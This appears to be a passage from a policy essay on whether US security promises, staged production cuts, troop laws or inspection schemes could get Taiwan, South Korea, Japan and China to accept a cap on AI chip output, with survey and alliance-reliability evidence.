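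American diplomats deliberately used "assurances" in the English text of the agreement, while the Russian and Ukrainian versions used a word meaning "guarantees". *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin* (Averre, 2026) reports that Steven Pifer, an American diplomat in the talks, had orders to get both delegations to confirm on the record that they understood their word to mean the English "assurances". Pifer recalls that when the Ukrainians asked what Washington would do if Russia broke its commitments, the Americans ruled out sending the 82nd Airborne Division but said "we will do things", though they never discussed the details.

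Russia seized Crimea in 2014, almost eighteen years after Ukraine sent its last warheads to Russia. Russia's foreign minister declined to attend a planned consultation in Paris. Bill Clinton, who signed the memorandum for the United States, wrote on its anniversary in December 2026 that Ukraine had met its obligations and had every right to expect the others to meet theirs, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026).

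Russia broke the central commitment of the Budapest Memorandum, which people often cite as proof that American promises are worthless. The United States had never promised to fight, and it later sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons and money. Pifer also doubts that Ukraine could have kept the warheads, because most of the infrastructure for maintaining them was in Russia. A working chip factory is worth far more to its owner than weapons the owner cannot maintain, so Taiwan would be in a stronger position than Ukraine was to demand exact terms.

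Leonid Kuchma, who signed the Budapest Memorandum for Ukraine, told Averre that he had trusted the international order and could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Vladimir Putin. He now wants any new security agreement to specify who does what in each situation. A chip deal written this way would state how Washington would respond to each kind of attack, including those short of an invasion. Precise terms would make a broken promise easier to recognise, but they would not force Washington to keep it.

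### How often do allies keep their word in war?

Estimates of how often states honour their alliances vary widely. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) found that they did so 74.5 percent of the time. Earlier studies had produced a considerably lower figure because they counted an ally as unreliable whenever it failed to fight, even if its treaty did not require it to. The 2000 paper instead checked what each treaty obliged its members to do.

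Their data stopped in 1944. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the period to 1816–2003 and found that states honoured only 50 percent of their commitments. The rate was 66 percent before 1945 and 22 percent afterwards. The most recent estimate, by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, falls between those of the two earlier studies, at about two-thirds over two centuries. They also found lower reliability after 1945, but traced the low figure for multilateral alliances to a few closely related cases.

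*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) discusses a finding that sounds worse for Taiwan, namely that the United States has fulfilled none of its alliance commitments since 1945. This figure is probably a poor measure of how well a US guarantee protects an ally, because it includes only alliances tested by war, and an aggressor is more likely to attack a state whose allies look weak or half-hearted. NATO's protection of West Germany, for example, isn't counted because nobody attacked West Germany.

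Suppose 80 of 100 alliances are reliable and 20 are not. Aggressors attack 5 percent of the states with reliable allies and 40 percent of those with unreliable ones, which makes four wars in the first group and eight in the second. Researchers would then find that allies kept their word in only a third of the wars, even though 80 percent of all the alliances were reliable.

An ally may therefore learn more from why promises are broken than from how often they are broken on average. Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found violations more likely among major powers, non-democracies, and states whose power or political system had changed since they signed. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from a University of California research institute, disputes the finding about democracies and attributes differences in reliability to the strategic setting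 and the opportunities to back out. On either account, Taiwan should worry that circumstances will change. The United States ended the 1954 treaty after its hostility to China faded, and it might likewise drop a promise made in return for a chip cap once the president no longer feared AI.

### Cutting output in stages

The ally could reduce its output gradually, rather than taking the whole loss at the start, and stop if the promise failed. Suppose the loss of 100 comes in ten yearly steps of 10, and the ally takes each step only if the promise has held so far. With a 90 percent survival rate, the ally gives up 10 at each step and receives protection with an expected value of 13.5. It should accept this deal even though it should have refused the one with the whole loss at the start, and it would gain at any survival rate above 67 percent.

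Fearon's analysis of disputed territory gives some theoretical support for cutting chip output in stages. He argues that the commitment problem causes war only if states cannot trade the land in pieces small enough to avoid sharply changing one side's chances in a fight. A chip quota can in principle fall by any percentage, but factories are harder to divide because each one costs many billions of dollars and its customers may leave once they expect further cuts.

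Protection is harder to divide, because the United States either fights for Taiwan or does not. But it could match each production cut with aid it can deliver in parts, such as a batch of weapons, a licence to build missiles or a year's funding for hardened air bases. Benson and Smith (2021) give another reason to go slowly. In *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, they argue that a new alliance can provoke its target to attack before the alliance takes full effect, and that limiting the alliance's strength or the speed at which it forms can make a peaceful bargain possible.

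Washington would object that ten years is too long for a president frightened enough of AI to propose a cap, and that most of the world's capacity would still be running if the cuts stopped early. A faster schedule of three or four steps would be more useful to the United States but would expose the ally to a larger loss at each step.

### Keeping idle lines ready to restart

An ally could also shut production lines without dismantling them. In the example with an initial loss of 100, a promise with a 90 percent chance of surviving each year has a 65 percent chance of failing within ten years. If idle lines let the ally recover 20 of its 100 whenever the promise failed, they would add about 13 to the deal's expected value, raising it from 88 to 101, just enough for the ally to accept. An American bond of 20, payable to the ally if the promise lapsed, would have the same effect, although Congress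 would have to set the money aside.

Idle chip lines are hard to maintain. Clean rooms need constant power and filtered air, lithography machines need regular service, and engineers without work leave for other jobs. TSMC would do better to switch some lines to phone or computer processors, which use the same generations of its process as AI accelerators. That would keep staff in practice and bring in some revenue, as far as demand for those chips allowed.

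The ally would then want a written right to resume production if its protection lapsed. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked similarly. Iran put about 13,000 centrifuges into storage under international monitoring and declared that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far beyond its level before the deal. Iran was an adversary and Taiwan is a partner, but the case shows that a party can accept a limit while keeping a large capacity in reserve, and that the limit has little effect once the party uses that capacity.

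A right to resume production weakens the cap even if nobody uses it. Suppose the idle lines could make 5 million H100-equivalents a year. If they restarted six months after a lapse, they would have produced 7.5 million within two years of the lapse. If Taiwan had dismantled them and needed three years to rebuild, it would have produced none in that time. The right to resume and the idle lines make the deal safer for Taiwan, but they also shorten the warning other countries would get before the cap collapsed.

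The trigger would also be hard to design. Formal notice to end a treaty would clearly count as withdrawing the guarantee, but a president's careless remark about the distance to Taiwan might or might not. If the trigger were loose, an ally that regretted its lost income could claim that almost any quarrel had released it from the cap. If it were strict, Washington could let its protection weaken without setting off the trigger. A president who disliked the cap could also end it by withdrawing the promise. Negotiators could require a year's notice before production resumed, which would restore some warning time, but the ally would spend that year with neither protection nor full output.

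### Laws against withdrawing troops

Congress already limits withdrawals from South Korea. The defence policy act that President Trump signed in December 2025 bars the use of its funds to reduce the American force there below 28,500 (The Korea Times' *Trump signs annual defense policy bill restricting USFK troop reduction*, 2025). In July 2026 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 212 for a stricter version for the next fiscal year. It would also restrict money from other laws, closing an obvious loophole. The draft also set a minimum of 76,000 troops in Europe (Washington Examiner's *House NDAA safeguards troop withdrawals*).

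Both versions leave the president a way out. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the restriction in the House bill would expire 60 days after the Pentagon certified that a reduction was in the national interest. Such a rule delays a withdrawal and forces the administration to defend it publicly, but does not prevent it. Congress also has to renew the limit in each year's act. A chip deal meant to last ten years would need a permanent law, which a later Congress could still repeal.

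A floor on troop numbers leaves out much of what makes an alliance work. In August 2026 Trump told the Pentagon to "substantially reduce" joint exercises with South Korea (Pitas, Lawder and Kim (2026), in *Trump orders Pentagon to cut back military exercises with South Korea*). Within days the two militaries shortened their annual drills and scaled back field training (Lee and Kim (2026), in *US, South Korea to cut length, scope of military drills*). The limit on withdrawals did not prevent this because no troops left. A better law would also cover exercises, ammunition stocks and the readiness of reinforcements, though presidents would resist such close control over the armed forces.

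### Would troops tie a president's hands?

American troops on allied soil may seem to solve the commitment problem, because a president could hardly ignore an attack that killed them. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument about the garrison in West Berlin, which was far too small to defend the city. He asked what its soldiers could do against the Soviet army and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Specialists call such a force a tripwire, usually defined as one too small to change the local military balance.

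Reiter and Poast's *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) disputes that tripwire forces work. Archives opened since the Cold War contain no sign that Soviet leaders planned to invade West Berlin, so the garrison there may have had no attack to deter. Korea offers a better test. Reiter and Poast argue that North Korea held back in 1949 because the South still had a substantial American force, then invaded in 1950 when only a small one remained.

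American deaths have not always led to war either. German submarines attacked two American destroyers in October 1941, killing 126 people, yet President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. After attacks killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew the rest. An aggressor might also win so quickly that a rescue looked hopeless. Reiter and Poast cite a 2016 war game in which Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours.

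Survey evidence supports this. In *The tripwire effect* (2023), Musgrave and Ward presented Americans with hypothetical attacks on US forces abroad and found that the deaths raised support for intervention far less than analysts commonly assume. People may react more calmly to hypothetical deaths than to real ones, and a president could stir up or dampen public anger. Slack, however, argues in a dissertation on cases that include Taiwan in 1954 that scholars underestimate the political power of small deployments, and that such deployments can deter a conventional attack under the right conditions.

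This research is fairly reassuring for Japan and South Korea, where American forces bring aircraft, ships and intelligence that would affect the outcome of a war. It is much less reassuring for Taiwan. By Reiter and Poast's argument, a few hundred soldiers on the island would anger China without doing much to deter it. A force large enough to change the military balance would take months to arrive, and China would see it coming.

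## Do the publics of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan trust American promises?

By April 2026 most Taiwanese doubted that American troops would come if China attacked. South Koreans had more confidence in American nuclear protection than in recent years, but a record share wanted nuclear weapons of their own. In Japan, poll results depend heavily on how pollsters word the question.

These views matter because elected governments would have to defend a chip cap to voters. An opposition party could ask why the country was weakening its leading industry in return for help that most people did not expect to arrive. Ministers know more than voters about war plans and private assurances, and they can sign an unpopular agreement, but a later government could win votes by leaving it.

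Polls on trust may measure whether people expect the United States to fight, consider it trustworthy in general, or approve of its president. Many people hold one of these views without the others.

### Taiwan

The most useful repeated survey is American Portrait, run since 2021 by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy. Its latest wave questioned 1,206 adults on 20–26 January 2026. About 34 percent considered the United States credible, down from 45 percent in 2021, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nearly 60% would 'resist' Chinese invasion without U.S. help*.

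The survey asks separately whether the United States would send troops if China invaded. In 2024, under President Biden, 31.7 percent thought this unlikely or ruled it out. A year later, with President Trump back in office, 42.4 percent did, the Taipei Times reported. Over the same year, the share who disagreed that the United States is a trustworthy country rose from 50 to 59.6 percent. Half of respondents already distrusted the United States under Biden, so Trump's return explains only part of this distrust. The 2025 figures imply that at least 17 percent of respondents distrusted the United States without doubting that it would send troops. Some of them may have expected it to fight for its own reasons.

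Other pollsters have found larger swings. In October 2024 the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a military think tank in Taipei, reported that 52.6 percent of Taiwanese expected American soldiers to come and more than 70 percent expected at least indirect help, such as weapons or food (via Taiwan News). In April 2026 a Democracy Foundation poll found that 57 percent did not believe the United States would send troops, and fewer than a quarter thought it would help militarily, according to The Star's *Trump effect?* (2026). The two organisations asked different questions, so the true fall may be smaller than it looks. However, both polls came before Trump's discouraging remarks in May 2026 about defending Taiwan.

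American opinion gives the Taiwanese some reason for doubt. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait* reports that 51 percent of Taiwanese expected the United States to send troops, but only 43 percent of Americans favoured doing so.

Doubt about American help does not seem to make Taiwanese people much less willing to fight. In January 2026 Academia Sinica asked whether respondents would resist "at all cost" if China used force, and more than half were at least moderately willing, according to IGCC's *Does Taiwan Have the Will to Defend Itself*. When the question specified that the United States would not deploy troops, 58.7 percent were still willing, the Taipei Times reported. In a talk at Stanford, the political scientist Wen-Chin Wu cautioned that such answers vary with age and wording, according to APARC's *Survey Reveals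 How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*.

Supporters of President Lai's Democratic Progressive Party generally trust the United States more than supporters of the Kuomintang do. His own voters might therefore accept an American promise in return for a cap on chip production, but he would need votes in the legislature from parties whose supporters are more sceptical. Washington could start to address that scepticism before any chip talks. The German Marshall Fund's *Taiwan's Growing Distrust of the United States* recommends modest steps, such as letting Taiwan's presidents stop in the United States on their travels, sending more congressional delegations and approving a double-taxation agreement.

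### South Korea

The Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, asks South Koreans whether the United States would retaliate with nuclear weapons if North Korea used one against their country. The share saying yes rose from 48.9 percent in March 2025 to 59.1 percent of 1,000 respondents in February 2026, the highest since 2022, according to the institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026). Fewer said yes when the question added that the United States would be risking its own security, but their share also rose between the two surveys, from 41.8 to 49.5 percent.

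This recovery surprised many people because, according to another Asan Institute paper, 74.2 percent of respondents in 2025 had expected the American commitment to weaken under Trump. The November 2025 agreement on submarines and nuclear fuel may have reassured some of them. The 2026 survey came before the submarine and fuel talks stalled and before Trump cut back joint exercises in August, so confidence may have fallen again since.

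South Koreans also distinguish between Trump and the United States. On a scale from 0 to 10, they gave the United States 5.90 in 2026 and Trump 2.91, less than they gave Japan's prime minister. Yet 97.1 percent thought the alliance would remain necessary. A South Korean president could therefore more easily defend a promise written into the alliance than one that rested on Trump's word.

Small changes in survey wording greatly change how much South Koreans appear to trust American promises. In 2023 the Korea Institute for National Unification, a government research body, found that 72.1 percent trusted the American nuclear umbrella. The same year, the East Asia Institute asked respondents to choose the likely American response to a nuclear attack. Only 34.4 percent expected nuclear retaliation, while 55.8 percent expected a non-nuclear military response. *Preventive Nuclearization* (Kim and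 Jeong 2025) cites both surveys. An American negotiator who relied on the first would greatly overestimate how many South Koreans expect the United States to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### How many South Koreans want their own bomb?

Support for a South Korean nuclear weapon has never fallen below 54.8 percent in the Asan Institute's polls, which have asked about it since 2010. It rose from 70.9 percent in 2024 to 76.2 percent in 2025, according to the institute's *Record 76.2% Public Support for Nuclear Armament* (2025). In 2026 it reached 80 percent. The latest survey also asked whether people would still support a South Korean weapon if it had particular drawbacks, and asked similar questions about bringing back American nuclear weapons.

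| Proposal and condition | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean bomb | 80.0% | 14.3% |
| South Korean bomb, with international sanctions | 63.0% | 27.4% |
| South Korean bomb, with nuclear facilities and tests in the country | 54.1% | 34.9% |
| South Korean bomb, with possible withdrawal of US troops | 52.2% | 34.9% |
| American nuclear weapons in South Korea | 60.4% | 24.4% |
| American weapons, with higher payments to Washington | 45.9% | 42.9% |
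| American weapons in the respondent's own region | 35.4% | 50.4% |

Other pollsters find less support for nuclear armament. In August 2026 Gallup Korea questioned 1,001 adults and found 65 percent in favour and 30 percent against. Support was 78 percent among backers of the conservative People Power Party and 60 percent among backers of President Lee's Democratic Party, according to The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026). A leader from either party would therefore have to explain to a majority of their own supporters why the country should keep relying on Washington.

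Foreign policy specialists are much more cautious. Cha (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, found that only 34 percent of the South Korean experts surveyed thought the government should consider the nuclear option. But Kim and Jeong report that 51 percent of the opponents in this survey would reconsider if they saw clear signs of American retreat, such as a troop withdrawal.

### Can a credible promise increase support for a bomb?

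Sukin (2020), in *Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire*, argues that a stronger American promise can increase South Korean interest in nuclear weapons rather than reduce it. The evidence comes from survey experiments in South Korea in 2018 and 2019, which gave randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the American guarantee. In the 2019 experiment, 58 percent of the comparison group supported a South Korean bomb, compared with 71 percent of a group that read that the United States would be very likely to use nuclear weapons if North Korea used them against the South.

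Sukin attributes this 13-point rise to fear of unwanted nuclear use. Some South Koreans worry that Washington would escalate a crisis too quickly, and they want a national arsenal partly to gain control over that decision. In *Yongusil 103*, a summary of the research, Sukin (2021) reports that one respondent supported a bomb "to contain the United States". The rise was larger among people who opposed any use of nuclear weapons.

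Jiyoung Ko's *Alliance and Public Preference for Nuclear Forbearance* (2019), also based on an experiment with South Koreans, reached the more familiar conclusion that people with more confidence in the alliance are less likely to want nuclear weapons. Ko explains this result by fear of abandonment, whereas Sukin's explanation is fear of being pulled into a war.

Kim and Jeong tested both ideas on the EAI's 2023 survey of 1,008 people. They found no link between fear of entrapment and support for a South Korean bomb, and suggest that Sukin's sample may have included too few older people. They did not find Ko's pattern either. People who expected American nuclear retaliation were about 8 percentage points more likely to support a bomb than similar people who did not. Kim and Jeong think this is because many South Koreans trust the United States now but expect it to decline. Respondents who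 thought the alliance was losing importance because of American decline were also about 8 points more likely to support a bomb. This was not an experiment, so unmeasured attitudes could explain part of the result. Someone who cares a great deal about defence may welcome both American protection and a national arsenal.

Sukin's and Ko's results could both be right if some voters mainly fear abandonment and others mainly fear American recklessness. Suppose 40 of 100 voters are in the first group, and a strong promise lowers their support for a bomb from 70 to 55 percent. Among the other 60, the promise raises support from 50 to 75 percent. Overall support rises from 58 to 67 percent. If 70 voters feared abandonment and 30 feared recklessness, the same promise would lower overall support from 64 to 61 percent. Sukin and Seo (2024), in *East Asia's Alliance Dilemma*, report signs of both fears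 in a 2023 survey of South Korea, Japan and Taiwan.

The kind of promise probably also matters. Sukin's respondents read about the likely use of nuclear weapons, which is more alarming than a general commitment to the alliance. The Washington Declaration of 2023 offered consultation. In the EAI's polls, support for a South Korean bomb fell from 69.6 percent in 2022 to 58.5 percent after the declaration, then rose to 71.4 percent in 2024, according to Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea's nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning*. The declaration's effect may have been brief, or other events may have caused both changes. For a chip deal, this evidence favours giving Seoul a lasting say in nuclear decisions rather than making a stronger threat to retaliate.

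### Japan

In spring 2025 the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper asked people by post whether the United States would really protect Japan in an emergency. Of the 1,899 respondents, 15 percent thought so and 77 percent did not, according to Asia Business Daily's *Asahi Reports*. In similar earlier polls, which used different methods, just over 60 percent were sceptical.

ROLES, a research programme at the University of Tokyo, obtained nearly the opposite result in February 2025, when it asked 2,000 people how likely the United States was to intervene militarily if North Korea, Russia or China attacked Japan. Most thought intervention likely. ROLES reports that most of the 2,146 people in its February 2026 survey thought so too. The word "genuinely" may explain much of the difference, since a voter can expect American forces to fight from their Japanese bases while doubting that Washington would put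 Japan's interests first.

The president also affects how people see the United States. Asia Pacific Initiative's *Japan-South Korea-U.S. Joint Opinion Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,037 Japanese online in August 2025. Those with a poor impression of the United States cited its president and self-centred policies, while those with a good impression cited its role in Japan's security.

Stronger nuclear protection would be harder to present as a reward in Japan than in South Korea. More than half of respondents in the 2026 ROLES survey opposed or were reluctant about both Japanese nuclear weapons and American ones on Japanese soil. Asked about imminent threats to Japan, 37.8 percent named being dragged into a war.

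Japanese opposition to building nuclear weapons may still depend partly on American protection. In *External Threats and Public Opinion*, Matsumura, Tago and Grieco (2023) gave respondents mock newspaper editorials about Japan's security. Some editorials described the American commitment as robust and others as no longer reliable, and some versions added North Korean nuclear tests or South Korean moves towards a bomb. The researchers found that the aversion to nuclear weapons could weaken as the security situation worsened. A failed chip negotiation that made Washington look unreliable could therefore affect Japanese opinion as well.

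### The question pollsters have not asked

The closest survey question on chips, from American Portrait in 2023, asked Taiwanese people about the silicon shield, including whether TSMC's importance could prompt the United States to send forces. The Taipei Times reported that 44.6 percent accepted the idea and 47.9 percent rejected it. Those who accepted it would probably see a cap as a loss of protection as well as income. The survey predates the 50-50 proposal of 2025, and according to APARC, the debate over TSMC's investment abroad has since become closely tied to how the public thinks about defence.

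No pollster seems to have asked people in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan whether they would accept lower chip production in return for an American promise. A rough parallel is Asan's question about paying for American nuclear weapons, where support fell by 14.5 percentage points when respondents heard that South Korea might have to pay Washington more, even though those payments would be tiny compared with the losses from a chip cap.

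A better survey would randomly assign each respondent to hear about a cap with no compensation or the same cap with a presidential statement, a joint resolution of Congress or more weapons. If 20 percent supported the cap alone and 28 percent supported it with a presidential statement, the statement would have raised support by 8 points. Researchers could also ask how long people expected each promise to last, since Kim and Jeong's results suggest that South Koreans worry less about American protection today than about whether it will still be there in ten years.

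## Would security payments to allies keep China out of the cap?

A US promise to defend Taiwan might persuade Taipei to accept a chip cap, but China would probably then refuse to join. China has its own chip factories, so a cap without it would not be global. Beijing would probably object much less if Washington instead lowered Japan's payments for hosting US troops or reserved chips for South Korea.

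China makes only a small share of the world's AI accelerators, but that share would grow if a cap froze production elsewhere. Suppose the world makes 20 million H100-equivalents a year, 2 million of them in China. If the cap holds output elsewhere at 18 million and Chinese output grows by half each year, China would be making 6.75 million a year after three years, more than a quarter of the total. After five years it would be making about 15 million, bringing world output to 33 million despite the cap. Tighter controls on chipmaking tools would slow this growth, but they also need allied consent.

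### What Xi asked for in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In May, Xi warned that the two countries could "come into conflict" if Washington handled Taiwan "improperly", ABC News reports. AI was lower on the agenda. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named weaponisation and runaway AI as risks for the leaders to discuss.

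In September, Xi publicly asked Trump to "oppose" Taiwanese independence, which Washington usually says it "does not support". Gan and Jiang (2026) report in *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* that China had made the same request privately in 2025. They quote Jennifer Welch, who advised both Trump and Biden on China, as saying that Beijing would use any change of wording to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support. Chew reports that the White House's summary of the summit did not mention Taiwan directly.

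At the same summit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Both leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An international body that set chip quotas would be close to that.

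Before the November meeting, officials were considering joint tests of advanced AI models, according to *AI Chip Dispute And Expiring Trade Truce Cloud Trump's Shenzhen Summit* (Scott, 2026). The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), does not mention these tests. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Trump repeats that the United States "does not support" Taiwan's independence, so he seems not to have given Xi the stronger wording Xi had asked for earlier. The account does not record Xi asking for it again.

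Two days later Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted experts who placed Taiwan "at the heart of China's core interests" and condemned Taiwan's governing party for relying on "external forces and military buildup" (*One-China principle unshakable, DPP's "Taiwan independence" attempts doomed to fail*, 2026). An American promise or arms sale to Taiwan in return for chip limits would fit that complaint. None of the published accounts of the three summits mentions a limit on chip production.

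### Why Beijing suspects a slowdown

Chinese state media treated the American call in September for slower AI development as an attack on China. A Global Times editorial called Dario Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). China Daily said the essay's purpose was "to blunt China's AI advance" (Morales, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, 2026).

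They had some grounds for this. As Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Amodei called for a slowdown but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. Experts quoted by Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* went further, arguing that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. If Washington strengthened its alliances around China to get allies to accept a chip cap, Beijing could make this argument even more easily.

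Newspaper editorials are a poor guide to what Chinese negotiators would accept. Xi has been more measured than the editorials. In Washington, he said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026)). Qi's experts also called for more coordination between major economies. This suggests that Beijing might discuss AI limits that did not lock in an American lead, but the Chinese government has given no public sign that it would limit its own chip factories.

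### Paying Beijing with Taiwan

Washington could make the opposite trade and loosen its support for Taiwan in return for Chinese limits on chips. Americans have suggested similar trades for other purposes. In 2011 Paul Kane, a former US Marine, proposed in the *New York Times* that the United States end military aid and arms sales to Taiwan if China wrote off more than $1 trillion of American debt. In 2015 the political scientist Charles Glaser proposed a "grand bargain" in the journal *International Security*, in which the United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan, and China would settle its maritime disputes peacefully and accept a lasting American military role in East Asia.

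The United States has also made such a trade. President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan to establish relations with Beijing. More recently, Trump called the delayed arms package a negotiating chip with China, though he was not talking about AI limits.

A trade of this kind would undo the American offer to Taipei. Suppose Taiwan thinks that agreeing to the cap would lower its risk of abandonment from 20 percent to 5. If Washington also promised Beijing that it would sell Taiwan fewer arms, and the risk rose back to 20 percent, Taiwan would gain nothing by agreeing. Washington could not count on keeping the concession secret, because Beijing would want the Taiwanese to know. Even changing the American position on Taiwanese independence from "does not support" to "oppose", which involves no weapons or money, would suggest to Taipei that Washington was willing to bargain over Taiwan's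 protection.

A supporter of the trade could reply that Taipei's consent matters less than Beijing's. Once the two largest powers had agreed, Washington could force limits on Taiwan by withholding American tools and software, much as it forced the island to close its research reactor in 1988. But a Taiwanese government that had lost both its protection and its growth would have little reason to help inspectors count its wafers, and might seek its own terms with Beijing. Weaker American support would also make a Chinese takeover more likely. If the factories survived a takeover, China would control most of the production that the cap was meant to limit.

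### Threatening to throttle China

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose putting pressure on Beijing instead. They argue that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries.

Washington can now restrict more chip sales to China than it could in early 2025. That August it let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and by December it had approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200 (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s (AI Frontiers, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*). Since an H200 is about as fast as an H100, those orders would supply more than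 three times as much computing power as South Korea's deal with Nvidia.

The United States could stop these sales on its own, because Nvidia is an American company. To restrain China's own chip factories as well, it would need the Netherlands and Japan to help cut off foreign tools, spare parts and repairs. These allies would have to give up sales for as long as the threat lasted, then resume them if China agreed to a deal. Resuming sales could be awkward for the Dutch government, which justified its 2023 controls on grounds of public security and would have to explain why machines once too dangerous to sell had become acceptable.

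Allies would also bear much of the cost. McFaul (2026) warns in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that trying to separate the American and Chinese chip industries would hurt companies in friendly countries, "first and foremost, Taiwan". China could also retaliate, as it already restricts the rare earths that advanced manufacturing needs. An American promise to defend allies would not replace those materials. Allies that joined the threat would probably ask for stockpiles, alternative suppliers or compensation.

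Beijing may also doubt that Washington would carry out the threat. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse the government of knowingly protecting loopholes that China exploits. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group says the United States has not settled whether to make deals with China or enforce the controls strictly, and considers a middle path more likely. Throttling also gives China another reason to build its own factories, so the threat would probably weaken the longer Washington relied on it.

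A deal that did not leave China in second place would require allies to cut production. Under a ceiling of 20 million H100-equivalents, raising China's production from 2 million to 8 million would force everyone else down from 18 million to 12 million, a cut of a third. Taiwan and South Korea would want far more in return for that cut than for a freeze.

Letting China buy a fixed share of the chips made in Taiwan would spare the allied factories. It would also partly restore the silicon shield, because China would have more to lose from a war that stopped production. However, Congress would probably resist the sales, and Beijing would not want to depend on a supply that Washington had just threatened to cut off.

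### Inspecting Taiwan without recognising it

A cap that includes China also has to bind Taiwan, which Beijing would not accept as an equal party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the way the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear industry. Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970 but lost China's seat at the United Nations the following year. Other governments no longer count it as a party to the treaty, though it still considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. IAEA inspectors visit its nuclear facilities under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the agency.

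Taipei would declare that it considered itself bound by the cap and open its chip factories to routine and surprise inspections. The representative offices that signed the 2026 trade agreement could sign the inspection agreement, together with the body that ran the cap, and the agreement could list the factories it covered. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) describes similar agreements that let the IAEA inspect particular facilities and materials in India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT. Such agreements don't cover unlisted facilities, but a new advanced chip factory would be hard to hide.

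China has lived with nuclear inspections in Taiwan for decades, so it can tolerate practical arrangements that avoid the question of whether Taiwan is a state. Taiwan also belongs, under the name Chinese Taipei, to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, whose leaders met in Shenzhen in November.

The draft treaty would be harder for Taiwan to accept than IAEA inspections are. China would sit on the Executive Council, which approves surprise inspections. Under Article IV, inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be present to approve any training run above 10²² operations, and either could refuse. If Taiwan followed the same rules, a Chinese official in Taiwan could block a Taiwanese laboratory's training run. Members would also have to report the location of every large group of AI chips, which could help China choose targets in a war.

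Negotiators could remove some of these problems. Under standard IAEA agreements, a government may reject individual inspectors, and Taiwan could have the same right. The technical body could send staff from other countries and give Beijing total output figures but not the layout of each plant. China would then have to trust the body's count, and would probably ask for the same discretion at its own factories.

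The three-way model also makes Taiwan depend on the United States as both its protector and its partner in the inspection agreement. An American president who left the cap could end Taiwan's place in it as well. Although the model gives Taiwan a way to take part, it gives Taiwan no reason to accept a lower output.

### Allies first or China first?

If Washington reached a deal with its allies first, it could then invite Beijing to join an arrangement that already covered nearly all advanced chip production. The "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* fits this sequence because its members would deny the best chips to countries outside it. The paper compares the agreement to the NPT, which reinforced the IAEA about a decade after that agency began work. But China did not join the NPT until 1992, more than twenty years after it took effect.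 China would have to join a chip cap sooner than that, and a cap that began as an American-led bloc would look like the containment that Chinese media already describe.

Several proposals, including the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, start with China. In September, the Center for American Progress urged the US and Chinese governments to use their AI dialogue to discuss slower development (*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

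If Washington talked to China first, it would learn which security guarantees Beijing could tolerate before offering them to anyone. The talks would also alarm Taipei, which would see two larger powers deciding the future of its main industry without it. Beijing could demand a concession on Taiwan before discussing chips, and an American president who had already announced the talks would find it harder to refuse.

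The United States could also act before asking other countries to. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation and then extending it to other countries may be good. *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians ...* argues that China would have strong incentives to agree if the United States slowed down first and offered an audit of both sides. Limiting American chip factories first would answer part of the containment charge without weakening any ally's protection.

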